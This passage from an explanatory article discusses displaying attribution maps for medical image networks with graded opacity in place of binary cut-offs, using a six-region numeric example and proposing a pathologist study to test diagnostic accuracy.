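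The same display would suit attribution maps in some respects. In the six-region example, regions 3 and 4 scored 0.11 and 0.09, with a cut-off of 0.10. A binary map shows region 3 and hides region 4, but a faded map shows them at 100% and 81% opacity, which better reflects how close their scores are. Fading doesn't prevent label flips, though. If region 3's score falls to 0.09, it still loses its outline.

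Unlike an attribution score, a brain statistic already accounts for noise, because it divides the response by its uncertainty. A region of an attribution map at 90% of the cut-off might therefore stay below it in every pass or cross it in half of them. For attribution maps made from repeated passes, opacity could instead depend on the share of passes in which a region crosses the cut-off.

Taylor and colleagues make their case mainly with worked examples. These don't show whether doctors would make better decisions with faded maps than with binary ones. Faint colour over healthy tissue could distract doctors or suggest disease that isn't there. Costa da Silva considers a study with pathologists necessary before attribution maps are used in practice. Such a study could present the same cases with both kinds of map and measure the pathologists' diagnostic accuracy, the time they take, and how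 often they notice that the network relied on the wrong area.
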